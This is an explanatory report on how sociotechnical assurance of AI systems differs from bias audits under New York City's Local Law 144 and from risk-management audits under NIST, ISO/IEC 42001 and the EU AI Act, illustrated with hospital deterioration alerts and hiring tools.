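# Sociotechnical assurance of AI systems compared with audits of bias or risk management alone

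## What audits and assurance are, and what they can examine

In an audit of an AI system, an independent assessor checks a specified target against stated expectations, so that the people responsible for it can be held accountable for the result. Assurance means gathering and judging evidence throughout a system's life that its outcomes and the processes behind them meet stated criteria. Two kinds of audit are common in law and business practice. A bias audit compares a tool's results across demographic groups, and a risk-management audit checks whether an organisation has, and follows, a process for identifying and treating AI risks. Sociotechnical assurance is broader than either audit and examines the model, the people who act on its outputs, the organisation that runs it and the people it affects.

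### A hospital alert and its parts

Hospital patients sometimes get worse quickly, and staff with many patients can miss the first signs. Stanford Hospital in California introduced an automated alert for this on one general ward in January 2021 and on three more by October. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model, the Epic Deterioration Index, is a regression formula that turns 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic record into a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician. Under the ward procedure, they should then hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible causes, but they don't have to take any particular action.

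The hospital chose the threshold of 65 after testing the index on 6,232 of its own patients. At that threshold, about one in five alerts was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five deteriorations. A different threshold would have changed the nurses' workload and the patients' chance of being noticed, even with the same formula.

The model is the formula alone. The deployment system is the model in one real use, together with its data, software, users, procedures, organisation and affected people. Epic Systems, the vendor, supplies the AI product, and Stanford, the deployer, uses it on people. If another hospital buys the same index but sets a different threshold and sends the alert to different staff, it has the same model but a different deployment system.

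Such a system is sociotechnical because its technical and social parts interact to produce the outcome. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) applied the term to Sepsis Watch, an alert for severe infection that they built at Duke University's hospital. A nurse watches the risk scores on an iPad and telephones the emergency physician, so the system includes the phone call as well as the neural network. Sendak and colleagues also include the beliefs and power hierarchies that shape a tool's use. For example, in interviews for the Stanford project, described in Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Deterioration Prevention with AI* (2023), staff who were not physicians often did not feel empowered to act when the team disagreed about a patient.

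The parts also affect one another. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an alert that predicts deterioration from how often and when nurses check on a patient and record it. The nurses both use the alert and produce its data, so a new charting rule on the ward could change its predictions.

Studies of the Epic index show that an assessment of the model can differ greatly from an assessment of its deployment. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It measured the probability that each score ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not. The Epic index came fifth, with 0.808. The National Early Warning Score, which staff can work out without a computer, reached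 0.829.

Gallo and colleagues found that the index did some good at Stanford, although the earlier evidence might well have led a hospital not to use it. They compared patients whose highest score fell just above 65 with patients just below, two groups that should otherwise be much alike. Emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, taken together, were 10.4 percentage points less frequent in the higher-scoring group. The margin of error is wide (0.8 to 20.1 points), and deaths did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Gallo and colleagues stress that they tested a package of model, alert and joint procedure, and cannot tell which component helped.

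A larger study from 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate among high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals connected the same index to their rapid response teams and trained staff to use it. A senior author, who is also an executive of the hospital group, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in care over the same years. These findings do not contradict the Yale ranking, because a middling predictor can still help if it brings the right people to the bedside. A test on stored records cannot detect whether it does.

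### Audit and assurance

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. Independence means that the assessor works apart from the engineers who built the system, though a separate team in the same company can qualify. The target has to be concrete, so a study of a hypothetical model that researchers trained for the purpose does not count, but an open-source model can stand in for the commercial product built on it. The expectations may be a law, a numerical threshold or a loose set of principles, but somebody has to state them. The findings must also inform a judgement that has consequences.

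Epic's own developers are testing the index if they measure its accuracy to improve the next version. If a separate office compares the index with a published standard and reports to a committee that can switch the index off, that office is auditing it.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction between audits and assurance from business accounting. In their account, an accountant's audit verifies a firm's statements and records, while assurance also uses employee feedback, observation and quality controls to examine how the firm produces them. They name three differences for AI. Assurance examines the processes that lead to outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, while an audit looks only at outcomes. Assurance also runs through the whole life of the system, whereas audits mostly come after deployment. Finally, assurance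 works with the people involved to improve the system, rather than only looking for what is wrong and where the system breaks a rule, as an audit does. An audit can therefore be a large part of assurance.

Audits and assurance differ in object, timing and purpose, and the difference in object is the most reliable. Timing is a matter of degree, since Birhane and colleagues recognise audits before deployment and during design as well as after release. Purpose is also a matter of degree. Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI* that since the 1980s financial auditors have had to advise managers on business risks as well as verify past transactions. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" partly because it suggests something proactive and possibly voluntary.

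Other sources use "audit" and "assurance" differently. Birhane and colleagues use "ecosystem audits" for studies of the communities and settings around an AI system; one example used workshops with front-line child welfare workers and affected families. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies "auditing" to the assessment of a whole AI company's safety and security practices, including continuous monitoring. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and lists bias audits and compliance audits among its techniques, alongside risk assessment and formal verification. Its scope runs from training data to the "broader operational context". The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession. The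 name of an assessment is therefore a poor guide to its content, and readers have to check what the assessor examined, when, and against which criteria.

In a 2022 article in The Regulatory Review, *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that assurance comes from technology, people, organisations, cultures and policies working together. He gave the example of a smoke detector, which protects a building only if there is also an evacuation plan and a fire service able to respond. Sociotechnical assurance applies this idea to AI by examining the whole deployment system rather than the model or the management process alone.

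### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional way to classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company assesses its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty such as a customer, or someone the counterparty hires, assesses the product, typically to check that it meets the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose assesses the product, usually against a standard fixed in advance. For the deterioration index, Epic is the first party and Stanford, as the customer, is the second. When the audit also covers the ward procedure, Stanford is assessing its own work and is therefore also a first party.

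Papers disagree on what to call an auditor that the developer pays. Suppose Epic hires and pays a consultancy to audit the index. Raji and colleagues would probably call this a third-party audit, since they use that term for a human rights assessment for which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation, but they add that the payment may disqualify it as "external" oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract. Birhane and colleagues would class the consultancy as an internal auditor, because they treat any auditor with a contractual relationship as internal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class it as an external auditor, and therefore not a third-party one.

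Definitions also differ on how to classify auditors from the same organisation. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team in the organisation as a second party. Kim and colleagues count everyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, could include other teams in the same organisation. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that the label deserves less attention than the institutional arrangements, namely who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who may read the report.

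### Technology-oriented and process-oriented audits

Mökander divides AI audits by what they look at. A technology-oriented audit concerns the AI system's properties and capabilities, which the auditor typically studies by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. A process-oriented audit concerns the provider's governance structures and quality management, such as how it trains staff, assembles data, tests before release and monitors afterwards. The Yale comparison of warning scores has the form of a technology-oriented audit. In a process-oriented audit of the Stanford alert, the auditor would ask who is responsible for the threshold, when anyone last reviewed it, and whether nurses have a way to report bad alerts.

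Technology-oriented and process-oriented audits have different origins. Many technology-oriented audits resemble field experiments in social science. In one such experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Outsiders can often run technology-oriented audits without the provider's permission, and these audits are well suited to looking for unlawful discrimination. Process-oriented audits grew out of IT audits and the management of technology risk. They depend more on the provider's cooperation, but they can trace a fault to its source, such as inadequate testing.

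Mökander observes that researchers who study technology-oriented audits seldom engage with those who study process-oriented ones. He wants auditors to link the two approaches in one procedure that also tracks effects on users and society over time. Tracking these effects matters because an auditor could combine the two approaches without ever speaking to a nurse or counting deaths. He calls technology-oriented audits "narrow" and process-oriented audits "broad", but these labels are slightly misleading, since an audit of management documents can cover harm very narrowly.

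### Four dimensions of breadth

Breadth is easier to judge along four separate dimensions. The table applies them to the hospital alert.

| Dimension | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | The index's accuracy on stored records | Also the alert, the staff meeting, staffing levels and the patient's outcome |
| Kinds of harm | Unequal accuracy between ethnic groups | Also missed deteriorations, alarm fatigue, loss of privacy and attention drawn away from other patients |
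| Period of time | One test before launch | Checks from design through years of use, repeated when software, staff or patients change |
| Whose criteria count | The vendor's or the regulator's | Also those of nurses, patients and families |

A single part, kind of harm or period, when an audit takes it by itself, is a facet.

Assessors often don't clearly distinguish an AI model from the system that contains it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, cites work that claims to audit melanoma classification systems but measures only model-level quantities such as sensitivity, the share of true cases a model detects. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites audits of police facial recognition that showed a system can meet technical criteria but fail broader sociotechnical ones.

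Raji and colleagues report that internal auditors sometimes prioritise the kinds of harm that are easy to measure. Critics have accused several technology companies of focusing on fairness while giving less attention to privacy, misinformation and whether the product works at all. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups. Even if that claim were true, it would not address the legal complaints about how the company obtained its photographs of faces.

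Audit findings can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the purpose of continuous monitoring as detecting changes that might invalidate earlier conclusions.

Criteria are the least visible of the four. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical ones according to their baseline, and notes that a single audit can combine all three. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and the people concerned may want different things. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, where the developer attends to the police who buy it, while the residents whose safety it affects may expect something else.

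The hospital evaluations differed in how they treated calls to the rapid response team. At Stanford, the evaluators counted each call as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent. In New Jersey, such calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays while deaths fell, and the researchers treated the calls as part of the remedy. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned hospital units to use the nurse-charting alert or to continue as usual. With the alert, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Stanford's main criterion would have counted those extra transfers against the alert.

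An assessment can be broad in one way and narrow in another. The Yale study covered seven hospital campuses and more than four years of records, but only one part of the system. The Stanford study covered nearly every part, from the record data to the bedside meeting, but assessed them by a short list of clinical events that the evaluators had chosen. A risk-management audit may cover every AI tool a hospital owns without examining what happened to any patient.

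## What a bias audit tests and what a pass means

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. It was the first law to mandate such audits of commercial systems. The auditor examines only the tool's output, which is one part of the deployment system, and checks for only one kind of harm, unequal results by sex and race.

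### Tools, groups and disclosures

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or make recommendations about candidates. It applies only when the employer considers nothing but the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law covers tools that only decide who gets an interview, but not software that only transcribes the interview.

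Whether a firm needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software as well as on the software itself. If two firms buy the same résumé-scoring model, and one treats the score as decisive while the other gives it the same weight as a recruiter's rating, only the first needs an audit.

The auditor compares men with women, seven racial and ethnic groups with one another, and each combination of sex and race. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form that employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form, in which case the city's rule would refer to a form that no longer exists.

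The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, but it need not offer them another way to apply.

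### Computing the impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 12% and 9%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group:

Impact ratio for women = 0.09 ÷ 0.12 = 0.75

The men, as the most-selected group, have a ratio of 1.

Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then finds the median score of all applicants, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides these "scoring rates" in the same way. But employers seldom interview everyone above the median. If 51 of 100 men and 49 of 100 women score above it, the published ratio for women is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits*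 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors report disparities along the whole range of scores.

The figures normally come from the tool's past use. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer that contributes its own data can rely on the pooled result. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected every published audit they could find, often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The rule also allows test data when there are too few real records. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another audit the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits like these provide little or no evidence of how a tool treats real candidates.

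The rule also does not limit the age or origin of the data, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. Based on the population figures in some published audits, they suspect that the applicants were not from New York.

### The four-fifths benchmark

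Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice screens out one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below this benchmark, but selecting 96 women instead of 90 would have raised it to 0.80. When vendors and auditors say that a tool "passed" a bias audit, they usually mean that its ratios were at least 0.80.

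Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 and keeps using the tool has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply. Under those laws the benchmark is only a starting point, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". When a tool's ratio is low, the next question is "does it actually measure what the job requires?", as former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. An employer may be able to justify a tool with a ratio of 0.75 if it tests a skill the job needs. Employers can still be sued over a tool with a ratio of 0.85.

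The benchmark's federal basis is also uncertain, because the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain it. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Supreme Court is due to hear a case on liability for disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of unintended discrimination, and according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, the case could affect employment law. Employers in New York would still have to calculate and publish the ratios, because the formula is in the city's own rule. But a low ratio might carry less legal risk, and that risk is much of the reason employers feel pressure to act on one.

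### Small groups and missing answers

The ratio does not reflect how many people it is based on. If only 100 men and 100 women had applied, selecting 12 men and 9 women would also give 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. A worked example in the city's rule has the same weakness. Seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, for a ratio of 0.789. If an eighth had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

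With large groups, by contrast, a ratio can clear the benchmark even when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the same example, 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. That clears the benchmark, but a standard significance test shows that chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. The rule does not require auditors to run such a test.

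Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. This avoids alarming figures based on very few people, but it removes the smallest minorities from the comparison. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

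Missing answers can matter even more. Gerchick and colleagues report that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for a large majority. To measure the possible effect, they assumed that every unidentified applicant belonged to a single group and recalculated that group's rate twice, first as if the tool had selected none of them and then as if it had selected all of them. Suppose 200 further applicants in the example had not stated their sex. If all were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 90 out of 1,200 and the ratio 0.63. If all 200 advanced, the women's rate would be twice the men's.

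On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which is still a large proportion of results that could change from pass to fail.

### Other measures and other populations

The impact ratio is one of many fairness measures, which can give conflicting results for the same tool. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) compares several of them on one model, which predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the results for white and non-white people.

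| Measure | What it compares | Gap | Flagged as bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | One group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other's | 0.64 | Yes |
| Statistical parity difference | One rate minus the other | 7 percentage points | No |
| Equal opportunity difference | The share of actual high earners whom the model identifies | 1 point | No |
| Average odds difference | Correct and mistaken favourable predictions, averaged | 2 points | No |

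The first two measures use the same pair of rates, roughly 20% and 13%. The gap looks larger as a ratio (about 0.65) than as a difference (about seven points). Rates of 80% and 73% would also differ by seven points, but their ratio would be 0.91, much closer to parity. The ratio is therefore the stricter measure when an employer selects few applicants, as most do.

The last two measures compare errors, so an auditor can calculate them only when the correct answers are known. Census records contain people's incomes, but an employer rarely learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. A model also can't always satisfy both kinds of measure. In the census data, the share of high earners is 19 points higher among men than among women. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce that gap and fail on the ratio. A model that closed the gap would have to make more mistakes about one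 sex than the other. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which inequality matters more, and an auditor who chooses after seeing the results can pick the measure that makes the model look fairer.

An audit's result also depends on the choice of reference population. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, even though 50 of the 51 people hired are men. Their own method also compares the data with the population at large, and it found white people and men over-represented in the census data set. The data date from 1994 and the comparison figures from 2020, so some of the difference may be due to demographic change. For a real job, an auditor would also have to decide whether to compare with all residents or only qualified ones.

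Galdon Clavell and Aumaitre work for Eticas.ai, which sells this broader kind of audit, so they have a commercial interest in their paper's argument. That interest does not affect the disagreement between the measures, which follows from the arithmetic.

### What employers have published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

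These numbers are low, but they do not show how often employers violate the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

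Nearly all the results that employers posted were favourable, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish good audits and withhold bad ones, but they cannot prove it. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that 0.8 benchmark, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A published low ratio can help a plaintiff or a federal investigator, so an employer may prefer to risk the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

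Gerchick and colleagues found a less favourable result in a larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex; none came from comparing men with women overall. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. A complete audit contains 23 ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. Gerchick, the lead author, works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code.

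Some vendors and auditors drew conclusions that their figures could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

### Faults of enforcement and faults of scope

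In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the review. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also test-called the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department that handles them. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so this left it with little to act on.

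The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI is one of the main sellers of these audits and stands to gain if employers follow that advice.

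Better enforcement would deal with missing reports, wrong calculations and lost complaints, but it would take a change in the rules to stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applies to them, or to create a public register of audits. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use, in force since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

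Other gaps come from the scope of the audit and would remain even if every employer obeyed the law and the city checked every report. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to compare results by age, disability or pregnancy, so software that automatically rejects older applicants could pass a flawless audit. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over such software.

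### What a pass leaves unknown

A pass does not show whether the tool can identify good employees. With enough applicants, a lottery would produce a ratio close to 1 for every group. To find out whether a score predicts performance, an employer has to compare it with how people later do the job, and the rule does not require that comparison.

A pass also doesn't show what recruiters do with the output. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the tool is one step in a process that may also include tests and several rounds of interviews. The impact ratio can show who ranked highly, but not who received an offer or accepted it. The audit result would be the same whether a recruiter skipped over highly ranked women or corrected a skewed ranking by hand. Candidates who ask for a human reviewer instead are no better informed, because nobody has to publish an impact ratio for the reviewers.

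The figures also leave out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only the strongest female candidates apply. Aware of its reputation, the company accepts men and women at equal rates. A model trained on these decisions would learn a higher standard for women than for men, and the impact ratio would not reveal it. The audit would also miss an advertisement that few women see, or a degree requirement that deters qualified people.

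### What the method does well

The audit is also cheap because it is narrow. An auditor needs only the number of applicants and selections in each group, not access to the model or records of who turned out to be a good hire. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say their software costs a fraction of what a manual audit does. They sell the software and give no prices, but their claim is believable because the calculation is simple.

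It is also easy to repeat, because two auditors with the same table and the same reading of the formula will get the same number. Interviews and judgements about an organisation's culture are seldom as consistent. However, the auditor's reading of the formula needs checking. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these were DCI audits of tools from one vendor, HireVue. DCI had combined the data in a way that sometimes compared groups with a group other than the one with the highest rate.

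Because the city prescribes one formula, results can be compared across tools and years. Gerchick and colleagues combined 11 auditors' work into a single data set, but they spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, which the city does not collect in one public place, and extracting figures from their many formats. A low ratio is a good reason to look more closely at a tool.

The law can also change employers' behavior before anyone reads the audit report. Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. One company told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

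## What a risk-management audit tests and what a certificate means

A risk-management audit examines the organisation that builds or runs an AI tool, mostly through documents and interviews. Unlike a bias audit, which needs a table of results, it can take place before anyone has used the tool.

### The records an auditor examines

The auditor usually starts with the organisation's AI policy, which sets out the allowed uses and who approves them. A list of roles should then name someone responsible for each system. The risk register lists what could go wrong and gives each risk a rating for likelihood and severity, an owner and a planned response. An impact assessment describes whom an individual system could affect and how. Treatment records show what the organisation did about each risk, and review records show whether managers later checked that it worked.

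A competent auditor also tests whether these documents match practice. If the register names a head of nursing as the owner of a risk, the auditor can ask her what she has done about it. Mökander notes that workplace safety audits similarly compare what a business does with its own policies and with the law.

### NIST's framework and the ISO standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations use it voluntarily. It has four functions:

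- Govern covers policies, roles and culture.
- Map covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect.
- Measure covers tests and metrics.
- Manage covers the choice of which risks to treat, and how.

Each function breaks down into outcomes that the organisation should reach. One outcome under Govern, for example, is having a way to inventory AI systems. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

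NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. A consultancy can compare a company's practices with it and write a favourable letter, but that letter carries only the consultancy's own authority.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI work. Organisations can be certified against it. The main clauses follow the layout of ISO's older standards for quality and information security. They require the organisation to assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and society, audit itself, hold management reviews and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify its choices in a "statement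 of applicability".

ISO leaves certification to separate certification bodies, and national accreditation bodies check the ones that are accredited. The certifier first reviews the documents and the organisation's readiness, then uses interviews and samples to check whether the organisation works as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

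The certificate means that the management system met the standard's requirements, within a stated scope, when the certifier sampled it. It does not mean that any AI product is accurate, fair or safe. If the vendor of the hospital alert had a certificate for its development work, that certificate would not cover a hospital's choice of threshold or its ward procedure. A buyer should therefore read the scope statement and ask for the statement of applicability.

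### One risk from entry to closure

At the threshold Stanford chose, about four in five deterioration alerts were false. Nurses who receive many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The table follows this risk through the records of an imaginary hospital with a similar alert.

| Record | What it contains | What the auditor confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register, January | Nurses may ignore frequent alerts; likelihood and severity both high; owner is the head of nursing | The risk has a rating and an owner |
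| Impact assessment, February | Patients whose decline staff miss could die or need intensive care | A manager approved the assessment |
| Treatment plan, March | Train all ward nurses; have them acknowledge each alert on screen within 15 minutes | The plan has a deadline and a budget |
| Treatment record, June | 96% of nurses trained; acknowledgements up from 60% to 95% of alerts | Training and software logs support the figures |
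| Management review, September | Target of 90% met; risk now rated low; action closed | The responsible managers signed the review |

Every record is genuine, and the auditor finds no fault. But acknowledging an alert takes one tap, and nurses have learned that the tap stops the reminders. Suppose the software sends 200 alerts a month. Before the training, staff acknowledged 120 of them and held the bedside meeting after 80. Afterwards, they acknowledge 190 and hold the meeting after 70. The share of alerts acknowledged, which is the hospital's chosen measure, has risen from 60% to 95%, while the share that lead to a meeting has fallen from 40% to 35%.

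A more demanding auditor might catch this, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to review whether their corrective actions worked. The auditor could ask why the hospital counted taps instead of meetings. But the hospital chooses the measure, and an auditor who only confirms that a review took place will accept it. Somebody has to watch the ward, or compare the alerts with the meetings and patient outcomes, to find the problem.

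Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, treat this pattern as a hazard in its own right. In their review of past disasters, they describe how incentives can lead people to carry out risk-management tasks for their own sake, whether or not they reduce risk. They also stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed. In the imaginary hospital, a patient can get worse unnoticed even when the software sends its alerts on time, the nurses acknowledge them on time and the register is up to date.

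### What the EU AI Act requires before deployment

The EU's AI Act legally requires much of this process for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The second covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A ward deterioration alert would probably fall into the second group if device law classes it as a product that needs outside assessment.

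The duties for the listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission acknowledged that the two European standards bodies responsible had already missed an August 2025 deadline.

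The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and keep the analysis up to date throughout the system's life. It must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* limits the duty to risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A vendor of the hospital alert would have to consider whether the alert's design produces too many false alarms and what training nurses are likely to have, but it would not have to solve a shortage of nurses. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit.

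**Quality management.** Article 17 requires the vendor to have a documented system for running its AI work. The system must include procedures for keeping records and reporting serious incidents, and an accountability framework, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the 2026 amendment, the effort must be proportionate to the vendor's size, and small companies can meet some requirements in a simplified way. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard for this article, prEN 18286. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, vendors that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a vendor prepare, but does not by itself create that presumption.

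Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must complete a **conformity assessment** to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the vendor does this alone for every listed use except biometrics. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, following the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. A vendor of hiring software can therefore declare its own product compliant. This is an audit, in the sense of an independent assessment, only if a separate team does the checking.

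Vendors of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedure in the safety law for their product, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body. The 2026 amendment clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. A system in either group needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

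**Fundamental-rights impact assessment.** This duty falls on some deployers. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
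- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the national supervisory authority. Under the 2026 amendment, the deployer can include or refer to relevant answers already in its data-protection assessment.

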